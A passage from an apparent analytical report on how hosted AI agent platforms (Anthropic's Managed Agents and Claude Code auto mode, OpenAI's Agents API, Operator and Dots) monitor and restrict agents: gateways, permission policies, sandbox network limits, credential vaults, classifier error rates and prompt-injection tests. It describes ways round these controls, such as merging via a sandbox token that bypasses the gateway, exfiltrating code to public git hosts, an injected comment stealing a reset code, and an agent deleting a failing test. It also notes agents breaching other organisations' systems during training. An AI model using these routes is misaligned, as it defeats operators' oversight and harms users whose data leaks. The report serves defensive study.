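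The weakness is that the check runs in the same process (roughly, one running program with its own memory and privileges) as the thing it checks. Other code in that process might alter the monitor, so the operator has to protect it by some other means. *Agenra*, which also draws its boundary inside a Python process, concedes that this "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticize Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit on the same grounds, quoting it as offering "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". They add that a library can inspect a tool's inputs but can't control what a second program started by that tool goes on to do. Zou and colleagues are proposing a rival design and have an interest in making the problem look large, but *Agenra*'s concession about its own boundary supports their criticism.

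In-process checks also have an organisational weakness. Oswal and Cadeddu call them the most common approach and structurally the weakest, and point out that the same team changes both the agent and the check, in the same release and under the same pressure. If a rule keeps blocking the build agent the night before a product launch, the programmer who wants the build fixed can delete the rule. When another team or company runs the check, the programmer needs someone else's agreement to delete it.

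A separate service has its own process, its own privileges and preferably its own machine, so a fault in the agent doesn't disable it. But separation alone doesn't enforce the service's decisions. In Oswal and Cadeddu's example, the service sends its decision back to the agent, which then proceeds or stops. This only controls a program written to obey the decision. Any other program has to be made unable to act, for example by withholding the credential it needs. A gateway that makes the call itself is therefore a stronger control than a service that only returns a decision.

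In-process checks are sometimes enough. Oswal and Cadeddu, who sell the alternative, accept them when an agent has a small, fixed set of actions, works within one trusted environment, and never has to prove to an outsider what it did. That would include an agent that looks up the opening hours of a company's shops, but not the build-repair agent, because it runs code that strangers publish to a package registry.

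The separate service can belong to the operator, a security firm or the developer. A hosted runtime is one way to provide the service to operators who would otherwise lack it.

### The build-repair agent under each arrangement

Suppose the agent can't get one test to pass, and the model outputs a command to delete the test file. The table shows how the developer could respond under the hosting arrangements described earlier. The table groups the plain model API with the packaged version in which the customer hosts everything else, because the developer has nearly the same powers in both.

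| Arrangement | See it | Refuse it | Pause it | Undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer serves only the model | Partly: the request, then whatever result the customer reports | Yes, until the reply is delivered | Barely: it can delay the next reply | No |
| Developer hosts the harness, customer hosts the sandbox | Mostly: the request and its place in the session, but only a reported result | Yes, until the command goes to the customer's machine | Yes, between steps | No, but the customer can |
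| Developer hosts everything | Yes, including the change to the file | Yes, in the harness or the sandbox | Yes, even during a command | Yes, if it kept a copy of the file |
| Customer runs an open-weight model | No | No | No | No |

The table shows powers that the developer could use, but a host may leave any of them unused. A developer that serves the model can always decline to write the command, so the largest difference in the "refuse" column is between the last row and all the others. Hosting makes more difference to pausing and undoing than to refusing.

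The final step of the job is different because the agent opens a change request on the git host. A developer that runs the gateway can refuse the call or hold it until morning. Once the call goes through, no arrangement can fully undo it. Someone can close the change request, but colleagues may have already read it and the git host may have sent notifications, so the developer needs to check actions like this beforehand.

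### What it costs to check every step

Checking actions before they run makes the agent wait. Joos and Pradel measured an average of 60 seconds per task without their system and 108 seconds with it. Model usage cost USD 0.0036 more per task, an increase of 38%. The increase was that small because fixed rules and stored earlier decisions settled nearly all of the 28,167 decisions. Only 7.8 per task went to a reviewing model, which took about 3.3 seconds for each. If every decision had gone to the model one after another, a single task would have taken an extra 25.5 hours and cost about USD 13.

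Simple rules are much faster. Hempel and colleagues measured a delay of about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request at the edge of their virtual machine. Referring doubtful cases to a model increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process and developers charge for) by 17.7% in ordinary runs on a benchmark with simulated tools.

A hypothetical calculation for the build-repair agent illustrates this. It assumes that one night's job takes 60 tool calls, which set off 30,000 file and network operations. It also assumes that a model review takes 3.3 seconds and costs USD 0.00048, as Joos and Pradel measured, and that a rule check takes 1.9 milliseconds for any operation and costs almost nothing.

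| Hypothetical policy | Added time per job | Added cost per job | Cost for 10,000 such jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reviews each of the 60 tool calls | 3 min 18 s | USD 0.03 | USD 288 |
| Rules check all 30,000 operations and a model reviews 10 | 1 min 30 s | USD 0.005 | USD 48 |
| A model reviews all 30,000 operations | 27.5 hours | USD 14.40 | USD 144,000 |

Three extra minutes won't matter for a job that runs overnight, but a programmer watching the agent work would notice a three-second pause at every step and might well look for a way to switch the pause off. The third policy is useless for a nightly job because the review would still be running when the next night's job began.

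The first policy takes little compute partly because each review is short. A monitor that rereads the whole session at every step reads 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 entries over *n* steps, which is 1,830 for 60 steps and 180,300 for 600. A job ten times as long therefore needs about a hundred times as much reading, although the host can reduce the compute by reusing work on text the monitor has already processed, or by having it read summaries.

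Keeping a trustworthy record also takes time. If the host signs each log entry before it lets the action proceed, requests queue up. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest saving the entry, letting the agent continue and signing shortly afterwards, though someone could alter the entry unnoticed before it is signed. They also argue that a checkpoint should refuse everything when it can't reach its policy service. An outage at two in the morning would then stop the build-repair agent and leave the build broken when the programmers arrive.

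## How do hosted agent platforms and tool gateways apply these controls?

Anthropic and OpenAI both document their hosted runtimes in detail. Both isolate the agent's code and can keep credentials out of its reach, but they leave most permissions to the customer, and the defaults are loose. By default, an agent on Anthropic's platform runs shell commands without approval, and an agent in OpenAI's sandbox has open access to the internet.

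### Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic released Claude Managed Agents as a public beta on 8 April 2026, and 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Notion, Asana and Sentry had already built products with it. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* explains the service using four concepts. An agent is a model with its instructions and tools, an environment is the configuration of the sandbox, a session is one run of the agent on a task, and events are the messages between the agent and the customer's software. A customer defines an agent once and can start many sessions, each with a fresh sandbox.

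Anthropic's first design, which kept all the parts in a single container, had other faults besides exposing credentials. If the container failed, the whole session was lost. When a session got stuck, engineers could see only its stream of events, where a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To find the cause, someone had to open a command line inside the container, which often also held the customer's data. Anthropic concluded that it essentially couldn't debug the system. A host that can't tell why a session has stopped would also struggle to tell whether an agent was misbehaving.

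Anthropic could have kept the credentials where they were and limited what each one could do. It thought this was too weak on its own, because it would have had to guess what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. An attacker could also have used stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions.

Anthropic moved the harness and the session log out of the container. The harness now treats the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a command and getting text back. If the sandbox dies, Claude receives an error message and can ask for a new sandbox. This safer design is also faster, because the service creates a sandbox only when a session needs it, which cut the median wait for the first output by roughly 60%.

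The separation also protects the session log. *Inside Claude Managed Agents*, an April 2026 review by the security company Pluto Security, points out that an attacker who takes over the sandbox can't alter the log. The customer can still delete a session and permanently erase its history, so the reviewers advise companies to archive sessions and restrict who may delete them. Until a session is deleted, staff can go through its log in Anthropic's web console, which Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* advertises as a way to inspect every tool call, decision and failure.

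### What Claude may do without asking

Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three settings for the tools that Anthropic's servers run:

- "Always allow" runs the tool at once.
- "Always ask" pauses the session until the customer approves or rejects the call, however long that takes.
- "Auto" has Anthropic's server judge each call and then run it, refuse it or ask the customer.

The built-in tools, including the shell, default to "always allow". Tools from an MCP server default to "always ask", because whoever runs that server can add new tools later, and those would otherwise run without anyone's approval. The customer can set a different policy for a single tool or remove the tool. A change applies only to sessions that start afterwards, so a customer who learns that its agent is running harmful commands has to interrupt the session as well as change the setting.

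Salerno and colleagues found that many people skim permission prompts or approve them by default, and "Always ask" has the same weakness. "Auto" should produce fewer prompts. The server bases its decision on the tool, the input, the agent's earlier calls and what the customer has asked for, so it may allow a command in one session and block it in another. In Anthropic's example, the server blocks a command that would delete a folder of reports. Claude gets an error message and the session continues. The customer's software can't override the block.

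The server infers what the customer wants from the messages that the customer's software posts as the user. It doesn't take instructions from web pages or tool results, where prompt injections usually arrive. A shop's customer-service agent is harder to protect, because the shop may pass on whatever a member of the public types, and the server will treat that text as what the shop wants. Anthropic warns that such text can get a call allowed, and recommends "always ask" for any tool that the end user shouldn't be able to trigger without review.

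### Where the sandbox can send data

Limiting an agent's network access reduces the harm a bad command can do. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes two modes. In limited mode, the sandbox can reach only the hosts (internet addresses such as api.example.com) that the customer lists, so an empty list blocks them all. In unrestricted mode, it can reach everything except hosts on a general safety blocklist. Anthropic recommends limited mode unless the agent needs sites that nobody can list in advance, because "Model behavior is not a security control". For example, Claude may respond to a blocked request by trying another way.

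The recommended mode wasn't the default when the service launched. Both Pluto Security and hi120ki, in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, found in April 2026 that the default was unrestricted access.

The build-repair agent needs only a git host and a package registry. Anthropic has a single setting that allows access to the common package registries, but it covers 36 hosts, including GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where anyone can create an account. An attacker who hijacked the agent might be able to send the company's code to a repository there. The company could instead list its one registry by hand, but it would then have to let the agent install packages during the session, because Anthropic preinstalls packages only when the setting is on.

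The list of allowed hosts may also be longer than the customer thinks. Pluto Security's reviewers allowed one host, then read the access token that the sandbox uses for outgoing traffic and found six more hosts listed there. The reviewers think these serve purposes such as error reporting, but none appeared in the configuration that Anthropic returned to the customer. A platform needs some such connections, but a company that has to document where its data can go needs to know about them. Any program in the sandbox could read the same token, so an attacker could learn which hosts would accept stolen data. The reviewers also tried to bypass the restrictions by removing the proxy settings and connecting directly, but every attempt failed.

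Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a credential store in which each vault holds one end user's passwords and tokens. Many programs expect to find passwords in environment variables, which are named settings that any program in the sandbox can read. Anthropic puts a meaningless placeholder in the variable, and a proxy replaces it with the real secret when a request leaves the sandbox. An agent that prints the variable therefore reveals only the placeholder.

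The customer can restrict the replacement to certain hosts. Anthropic notes that without this restriction, the sandbox's network policy is the only limit on where the secret can go. The customer can also restrict the replacement to the request's header, where most services look for a key. The body is riskier because the agent often assembles it from the material it is working with, some of which an attacker may have written.

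Placeholders don't work for every program. Some services require a signature that the program calculates from the secret, and a signature calculated from the placeholder is wrong. The protection also covers only outgoing requests, so if a service replies with a new access token, the token arrives in the sandbox in readable form.

### OpenAI's Agents API

OpenAI released the Agents API as a public beta on 10 September 2026. OpenAI runs the harness, the same one that powers its coding agent, Codex. The customer can run the sandbox at OpenAI, on its own infrastructure, or with one of nine partners, including Cloudflare, Oracle, Vercel and E2B. E2B's *OpenAI Agents API* explains that OpenAI keeps the session state even when the sandbox runs elsewhere.

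OpenAI publishes the source code of the Codex harness, so outsiders can search it for faults, but customers can't confirm from this that OpenAI's servers run exactly the published version. The harness can also divide a task among parallel subagents, each with its own context, so a monitor that read only the main agent's messages would miss much of what happened.

Outbound network access is on by default in the sandboxes that OpenAI hosts. The customer can turn it off or restrict it to a list of one to 100 hosts, each named exactly. A company can also save its network rules in a template. Sessions that use the template can tighten the rules but not loosen them, which helps prevent programmers from removing safeguards to meet a deadline. However, MCP servers that run inside the sandbox currently need open network access, so a customer who wants to use them has to give up the host list.

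OpenAI's vaults work much like Anthropic's, with placeholders that a proxy replaces only for approved hosts. Anthropic rechecks credentials periodically, so deleting one takes effect in running sessions. OpenAI, by contrast, warns that deleting a credential doesn't stop a running session, and that a sandbox keeps the credential it started with even after the customer replaces it in the vault. An OpenAI customer that suspects a theft should therefore cancel the session and revoke the token at the service that issued it. Revoking the token is wise on either platform, since someone else may already have a copy.

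OpenAI's customers can require human approval by using function tools, which the customer's own software runs. The software can wait for a person's answer before acting. OpenAI's *Agents API* links to an example agent that investigates system failures and requests approval for recovery actions. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* lists approvals, tracing and recovery among the jobs of a harness that customers run themselves with OpenAI's kit.

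### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Google announced Managed Agents in its Gemini API as a preview in *Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API*. A customer can start an agent with one call. According to Schmid's *Gemini Managed Agents* (2026), the agent then runs code, installs packages, manages files and browses the web in an isolated Linux sandbox, and the customer doesn't have to run any servers or an agent loop. According to Google's *Antigravity agent*, the main agent runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the agent's identifier from September 2026 still contains the word "preview".

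Google's customers start with a finished agent and can add instructions, skills and data to it, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers define their own agents. Google also offers a finished agent for research. A host that designed the agent should know its normal behaviour better, which could make odd behaviour easier to notice, although this advantage shrinks as customers add their own material.

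Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service can both run agents built on other developers' models. If an agent based on Claude runs on one of them, Amazon or Microsoft controls the runtime, and Anthropic has at most the control that comes with serving the model. But Anthropic also offers its own Managed Agents through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so customers of those clouds have to check which company runs the harness.

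### How a gateway handles one request

Suppose the build-repair agent has fixed the code and is about to open a change request on the git host, which offers its functions as MCP tools. The request goes through six steps.

1. **Request.** The model names the tool and supplies the inputs: the repository, the branch and a description of the fix. If the customer hasn't enabled that tool for the session, Anthropic's server refuses the call without consulting any policy.
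2. **Identity check.** The gateway has to know whose agent is calling. Anthropic's proxy receives a token tied to the session, and the customer has already chosen which vaults that session may use. Because each vault belongs to one end user, the git host can record the change under the right person's account. The check establishes which session sent the request, but it can't reveal whether a prompt injection was behind it.
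3. **Policy decision.** The platform allows the call, refuses it or waits for approval. OpenAI's customers can also list the tools an agent may use on each server. The example in OpenAI's documentation allows an agent to search for bug reports and read them, and gives it no tool that changes anything.
4. **Credential attachment.** The gateway looks for a credential that matches the server's address. If several vaults contain one, Anthropic uses the first match, while OpenAI lets the customer specify which to use. If there is no match, Anthropic tries the call without a credential, and the git host will normally reject it.
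5. **Call.** The gateway sends the request. The git host then applies its own rules, such as whether this token may merge changes, and the result goes back to the model.
6. **Log entry.** Anthropic's log records the tool, the inputs and the permission decision, along with the policy that produced it. Under "auto" it adds a reason for any refusal or pause. Part of this entry has to exist before the call runs, since a person can't approve a call they haven't seen.

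A web request from a command-line program in the sandbox bypasses this gateway, as a push does. The proxy that fills in the placeholder doesn't distinguish between requests to open a change and requests to merge it. If the software company disables the merge tool but stores a token with full rights for use in the sandbox, the agent can still merge its own work from the command line. To prevent this, the company has to issue a token without merge rights or keep the token out of the sandbox route.

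Rules about the details of a tool call, which Oswal and Cadeddu want gateways to check, are also difficult to express. Anthropic's "always allow" and "always ask" policies apply to a whole tool. "Auto" examines the inputs, but the customer can't set a fixed limit for it to enforce. A shop that wants its agent to refund up to €50 without approval can write a custom tool and check the amount in its own code. Anthropic's permission policies don't cover custom tools, so the shop is responsible for making that check work.

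### Who writes the rules

On both platforms the customer writes most of the policy, choosing the tools, the hosts, the credentials and the calls that need approval. Anthropic decides how "auto" judges a call, which sites are on the safety blocklist, and which hosts the package switch opens (a list it can change without the customer's agreement). Outside parties also set part of the policy, since the owner of an MCP server decides which tools it offers, and the provider of the service behind it decides what each token permits.

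| | Claude Managed Agents, hosted by Anthropic | OpenAI's Agents API |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and session log | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Sandbox | Anthropic or the customer | OpenAI, the customer or a partner |
| Gateway for MCP tools | Anthropic | OpenAI, or the customer for servers that connect from its own sandbox |
| Shell commands by default | Run without approval | The harness runs them directly in the sandbox |
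| MCP tools by default | Need approval | The customer can list the permitted tools |
| Internet access by default | Unrestricted as of April 2026, apart from the blocklist | Open |
| What the customer can change | Tools, approvals, hosts, credentials | Tools, hosts, credentials, templates |
| What the customer can't change | Refusals under "auto", the safety blocklist | A session can't loosen its template's network rules |

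Customers who run the sandbox on their own machines take over some of this work. Anthropic, for instance, tells them to run their own proxy if they want to use placeholders in place of secrets. Customers don't always have to host the sandbox themselves to give an agent access to private systems, though. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes tunnels that let a hosted agent reach MCP servers inside a company's network.

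### Protecting the customer or serving the developer's safety aims

Almost all of these controls protect the customer. Vaults stop thieves from taking its passwords, host lists make it harder to steal its data, and approvals catch mistakes before they damage its systems. But a developer that worries about misaligned models or malicious operators needs checks that look for misbehaviour and that the customer can't switch off.

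The safety blocklist is the clearest documented case, because it applies even to customers who choose unrestricted access, but it is a modest control. Anthropic warns that the list doesn't limit which other sites the agent reaches or what the agent does there, and *Cloud environment setup* doesn't give the list's contents.

"Auto" offers little protection against a customer who means harm. The customer can't override a refusal, and the server rates some calls as high-risk no matter who asks for them. But the customer decides whether to use "auto", and a fraudster would pick "always allow" instead. The server also treats the customer's messages as evidence that a call is legitimate. This design makes sense if the aim is to protect a well-meaning customer from its own agent.

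Anthropic could observe much more than these settings require. Pluto Security found that the proxy decrypts and re-encrypts the sandbox's outgoing traffic, so Anthropic can read the contents of each request, including any password the customer has written directly into its code. The finding doesn't show that anyone reviews the traffic for signs of misuse.

The same reviewers tried prompt injections and watched for a separate safety system to step in, but saw none. Claude refused the injected instructions by itself. Anthropic had already documented such a system for Claude Code, where a second model evaluates each proposed action before it runs. The reviewers did not rule out that a similar system was running unannounced in Managed Agents, and their test predates the current description of "auto".

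OpenAI's *Sandbox security* consists of steps for the customer, such as isolating workloads, limiting network access and keeping long-lived credentials out of the sandbox, and doesn't mention any monitoring by OpenAI. Anthropic's pages on permissions and sandboxes don't describe resampling, checks for a model that evades oversight, or comparisons across customers.

Developers may leave this out because a detailed account of a monitor would help attackers avoid it, or because they cover misuse in their general terms for all API customers instead of in the manual for one product. The checks also may not exist. Neither customers nor anyone trying to judge how much safety hosting adds can tell from the documentation which explanation is right.

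The documented controls do least for careless operators, who were a main reason for wanting developers to host agents. These operators get an isolated sandbox and a session log by default, but they get vaults, host lists and automatic review only if somebody sets them up. Anthropic could narrow this gap by making "auto" the default for the shell, since the server can already do the checking. Operators would then face some refusals they can't override, and a legitimate job blocked at night could fail before anyone is awake to find another way to do it.

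## What does a developer gain by hosting the computer an agent uses?

Code sandboxes and tool gateways mostly check commands and named tools, but many everyday tasks involve neither. An agent that books a table or reorders groceries usually has to work through websites made for people. When a model operates such software through the screen, which is called "computer use", its actions are harder to check. A developer that hosts the computer can partly make up for this, and can keep the agent away from the user's own files.

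### Clicks instead of tool calls

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early agent of this kind, Operator. The model receives a screenshot of a browser, interprets it, and replies with a click, a scroll or some typing. The harness carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. According to OpenAI, the loop continues until the model decides that the task is complete or that it needs the user.

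When the build-repair agent opens a change request through a gateway, the gateway receives the name of the tool, the repository and the branch. With computer use, the harness may receive only an instruction to click at a point on the screen. That click could buy a sofa or close an advertisement, depending on the page. Enforcing a rule about purchases therefore requires something that can recognise a purchase from a picture, usually another model. Fixed rules are much less useful here than in Joos and Pradel's system, where they settled nearly all the decisions and kept costs low.

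Models can also misread the screen. When Operator had to copy an API key or a Bitcoin wallet address, it almost always transcribed the characters from the screen instead of using copy and paste, and it made mistakes. Newer models probably read more accurately, but most monitoring systems would still see a payment to a misread address as an ordinary payment.

Some websites now give agents tools again. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes support for WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a site offer functions for ChatGPT to call directly. Site owners have to build those functions first, so agents will still need to use the screen for a long time.

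### The user's machine or the developer's

OpenAI offers computer use both on computers it hosts and on the user's own machine. On the user's machine, ChatGPT can operate desktop programs and fill in forms on sites where the user has already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. A Chrome extension also gives it access to the user's open tabs, signed-in sessions and cookies (small files that let a website remember a visitor), according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. This access lets the agent start work at once, but an attacker who hijacks the agent gets the same access.

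The alternative is a browser on a computer in OpenAI's cloud. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that this keeps the agent away from the tabs, browsing history and passwords on the user's computer. The agent also keeps working after the user shuts the laptop.

Hosting the computer gives a developer control over the machine beyond what appears on its screen. It helps less with monitoring. The model needs a screenshot to choose each step, so OpenAI receives the screenshots wherever the computer is and could run the same monitor on them in either case.

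For example, when the cloud browser reaches a login page, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the agent pauses. The user then types the password into a form that sends it straight to the browser, so the agent's model never receives it.

OpenAI can also cut the browser off from the internet. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in which ChatGPT browses only stored copies of pages and sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. A hidden instruction may still reach the model, but the model can't use a web request to send the user's data to the attacker. This is a strong control, and its browsing restriction depends on OpenAI running the machine that makes the requests. But Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* reports that the setting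 also disables agent mode, so people who want an agent to act for them can't use Lockdown Mode.

Websites benefit too, because a hosted browser can sign its requests. ChatGPT agent did this, and so does its successor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's cloud browser allowlisting* explains how site owners can recognise the traffic and decide what to allow.

A developer can impose some limits without hosting anything. Atlas was a browser from OpenAI that ran on the user's computer, and OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* states that its agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files or open other programs. OpenAI could build in these limits because it wrote the browser. (OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, an index of help pages, now lists Atlas as retired.)

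### From Operator to Dots

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a research preview for a small group of users, who were supposed to direct and oversee it. It released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You* (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent had its own virtual computer and could run code and connect to outside applications. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it later withdrew. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, a product for longer tasks, and to its cloud browser.

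At launch, the cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites or complete payments. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* now says the browser can work on signed-in sites, pausing when it needs information, a login or a confirmation.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI announced Dots, always-on agents with their own cloud computers. A user gives a dot a goal, and it keeps working after the conversation ends. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* reports that each dot runs in an isolated virtual machine, separate from the user's laptop unless the user lets the dot work there too. A dot may also find work for itself. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes one that found that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared an invoice, and sent it once the tester agreed. A user may first learn of such a task when the dot asks for approval, whereas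 an Operator user had asked for the task and was supposed to be watching.

### How OpenAI tested Operator's safeguards

OpenAI planned for three sources of harm: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, and a website that attacks the agent.

To measure mistakes, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks. It made 13 errors, and the user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. On a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

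OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions and other high-stakes decisions, which it considered too risky even with confirmation. It also blocked websites that could help users break its rules. On email and other sensitive sites, a setting called "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. The system card includes no test results for watch mode or the website blocking.

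OpenAI used two defences against prompt injection. It trained the model to resist, which cut the success rate of 31 test attacks from 62% to 23%. A separate monitor checked the screen and paused the agent when it detected a possible attack. The monitor caught 99% of 77 attacks written by testers.

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to a newer model, based on its o3 model, and repeated several of the tests.

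| Safeguard | Test | January 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses illicit tasks | Internal test set | 97% | 100% |
| Asks for confirmation when needed | 607 tasks | 92% | 94% |
| Refuses high-risk tasks such as banking | Synthetic test set | 94% | No new figure |
| Model falls for prompt injection (lower is better) | 31 scenarios | 23% | 20% |
| Monitor catches prompt injection | 77 attempts | 99% | Same monitor |

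The newer model asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test. It also wrongly refused fewer harmless tasks, 13% compared with 30%.

The monitor's result is the most relevant to hosting, because it shows how fast a developer can make a central update. After one session in which testers found new attacks, OpenAI raised the detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. But the speed suggests that OpenAI tuned the monitor on attacks like the ones it was tested against, so a new kind of attack might well get through more often.

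The monitor also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300, and a long task can involve hundreds of screens. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real one, and users could soon learn to dismiss its warnings.

These figures describe a product and a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Its help page for ChatGPT agent lists the same kinds of safeguards, including confirmations, watch mode and a monitor for prompt injection, and warns that they don't eliminate all risks. For Dots, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* reports that the system can pause or stop a dot when it detects malicious instructions or behaviour. Neither TechRadar's report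 nor Engadget's includes a success rate, and one can't be inferred from the 2025 results for a supervised browser agent.

### What Dots may do without asking

Dots have built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask. When a dot does research on its own initiative, it has read-only access to connected apps, so it can't send messages, change anything in an app, or control the browser or computer.

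Other actions need the user's consent. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* reports that a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, requires approval and a biometric check such as a fingerprint. A dot can also make approved purchases with a card the user has saved on a shop's website. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026), dots ask before important actions and need approval to fill in a login from a password manager.

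Users can add custom rules about which actions require approval. Tom's Guide suggests, for example, that a dot should never send an email until the user has approved the exact wording and recipients, and that it should treat a budget as a limit, not permission to spend. It also warns that telling a dot to respect privacy doesn't restrict its access. Disconnecting an app removes the dot's access to that app but doesn't erase what the dot has already remembered.

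Users can pause a dot from its profile, but they may have to separately stop its scheduled tasks and any work it has passed to ChatGPT Work or Codex. In December OpenAI began adding a screen that lists a dot's current tasks. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that users can stop tasks there.

At launch, Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland couldn't use Dots. OpenAI announced on 2 December 2026 that it was opening the service to them, and extended it to the cheaper Plus plan ($20 a month).

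### When users approve without reading

OpenAI's confirmation tests measured how often the model asked users to approve an action, but not how often users noticed a mistake before approving it. The protection depends on both.

How much harm confirmation requests prevent depends on how often users catch the mistakes they are asked about. In OpenAI's first test, five tasks in 100 ended in a mistake that was serious or hard to undo. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would produce 50 such mistakes. As a rough calculation, if the model asks before 92% of them, four remain when users catch every mistake they are asked about, and 27 remain when they catch half. The second case may be more realistic, since fewer than half of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they read permission requests carefully. Those people were using coding agents, though, and someone about to spend their own money may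 pay closer attention.

Overall approval rates, like the 93% for Claude Code, don't show whether users of consumer agents get approval fatigue either. To measure fatigue, a developer would have to insert some requests that users should reject and count how many they approve. Yan's experiment with simulated agent actions came close to this.

People might be more likely to read confirmation requests if they received fewer of them. The instructions published in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) required Operator to ask for confirmation before the last step of a task with outside effects, such as a purchase or a deletion, but not before adding an item to a shopping cart. OpenAI has since made Dots ask again less often about actions the user has already allowed. This should make the remaining requests easier to notice, but it also applies old approvals to new situations. For example,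 a user who let a dot reschedule one dentist's appointment may not want it to move a job interview.

Watch mode prevents careless clicking by requiring the user to stay on the page. This suits tasks that a user can watch for ten minutes, but an always-on agent is supposed to work while its user is asleep or in a meeting, so it must either wait for the user or act without supervision.

### The accounts behind the browser

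A separate computer protects the user's files, but most of what an attacker wants is in online accounts. In an example on OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent, a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check their calendar and email. The agent reads a malicious comment on a web page, with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to another site. The attack could succeed without the agent accessing the user's laptop.

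Keeping passwords from the model doesn't fully solve this. Notebookcheck points out that the cloud browser stays signed in after a task, and that a stolen login cookie can open the account without the password or the second factor. An agent that is already signed in can use the account without stealing the cookie. Users can reduce the risk by signing out and clearing the browser's data after sensitive tasks, but then they have to sign in again, which is a nuisance with an agent that works every day.

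Hosting can also leave a business customer with a less complete record of what the agent did than the developer has. With ChatGPT agent, the logs that companies could export for compliance contained the conversation but not the agent's actions on its virtual computer. A security team investigating a strange email could have found the employee's request in those logs, but not what the agent clicked. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* warns that the data agentic tools collect could itself become a target for exploitation.

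The most reliable protection is to give the agent access to less. A user can connect a calendar but not email, or open a separate shop account with no saved card. OpenAI also plans to give each dot its own email address, so that a user can forward a price quote and ask the dot to compare it with other offers. A dot that receives only that message can't leak the rest of the inbox, even if it follows instructions from a malicious web page.

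## How well have developer-run controls worked?

Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic has published detailed error rates for auto mode, and in its tests the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Developers' oversight of agents on their own infrastructure has a much worse record. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during training or tests, and OpenAI took weeks to discover one of these breaches.

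### Automatic review in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check by the classifier, because users can review the edits in the project's version history. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive tool results either, as a defence against prompt injection. The classifier's fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about each blocked action and makes the final decision.

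Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the employee wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. The classifier's first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the real actions and 1.8% of the artificial attempts, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic accepted the full classifier's extra misses to remove about 95% of the false alarms.

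The 17% figure comes from nine missed actions in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee rejected or someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, which a classifier might also find harder to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Operators who write precise instructions will probably get better protection than those who write vague ones, so auto mode may help careless operators less than its average performance suggests.

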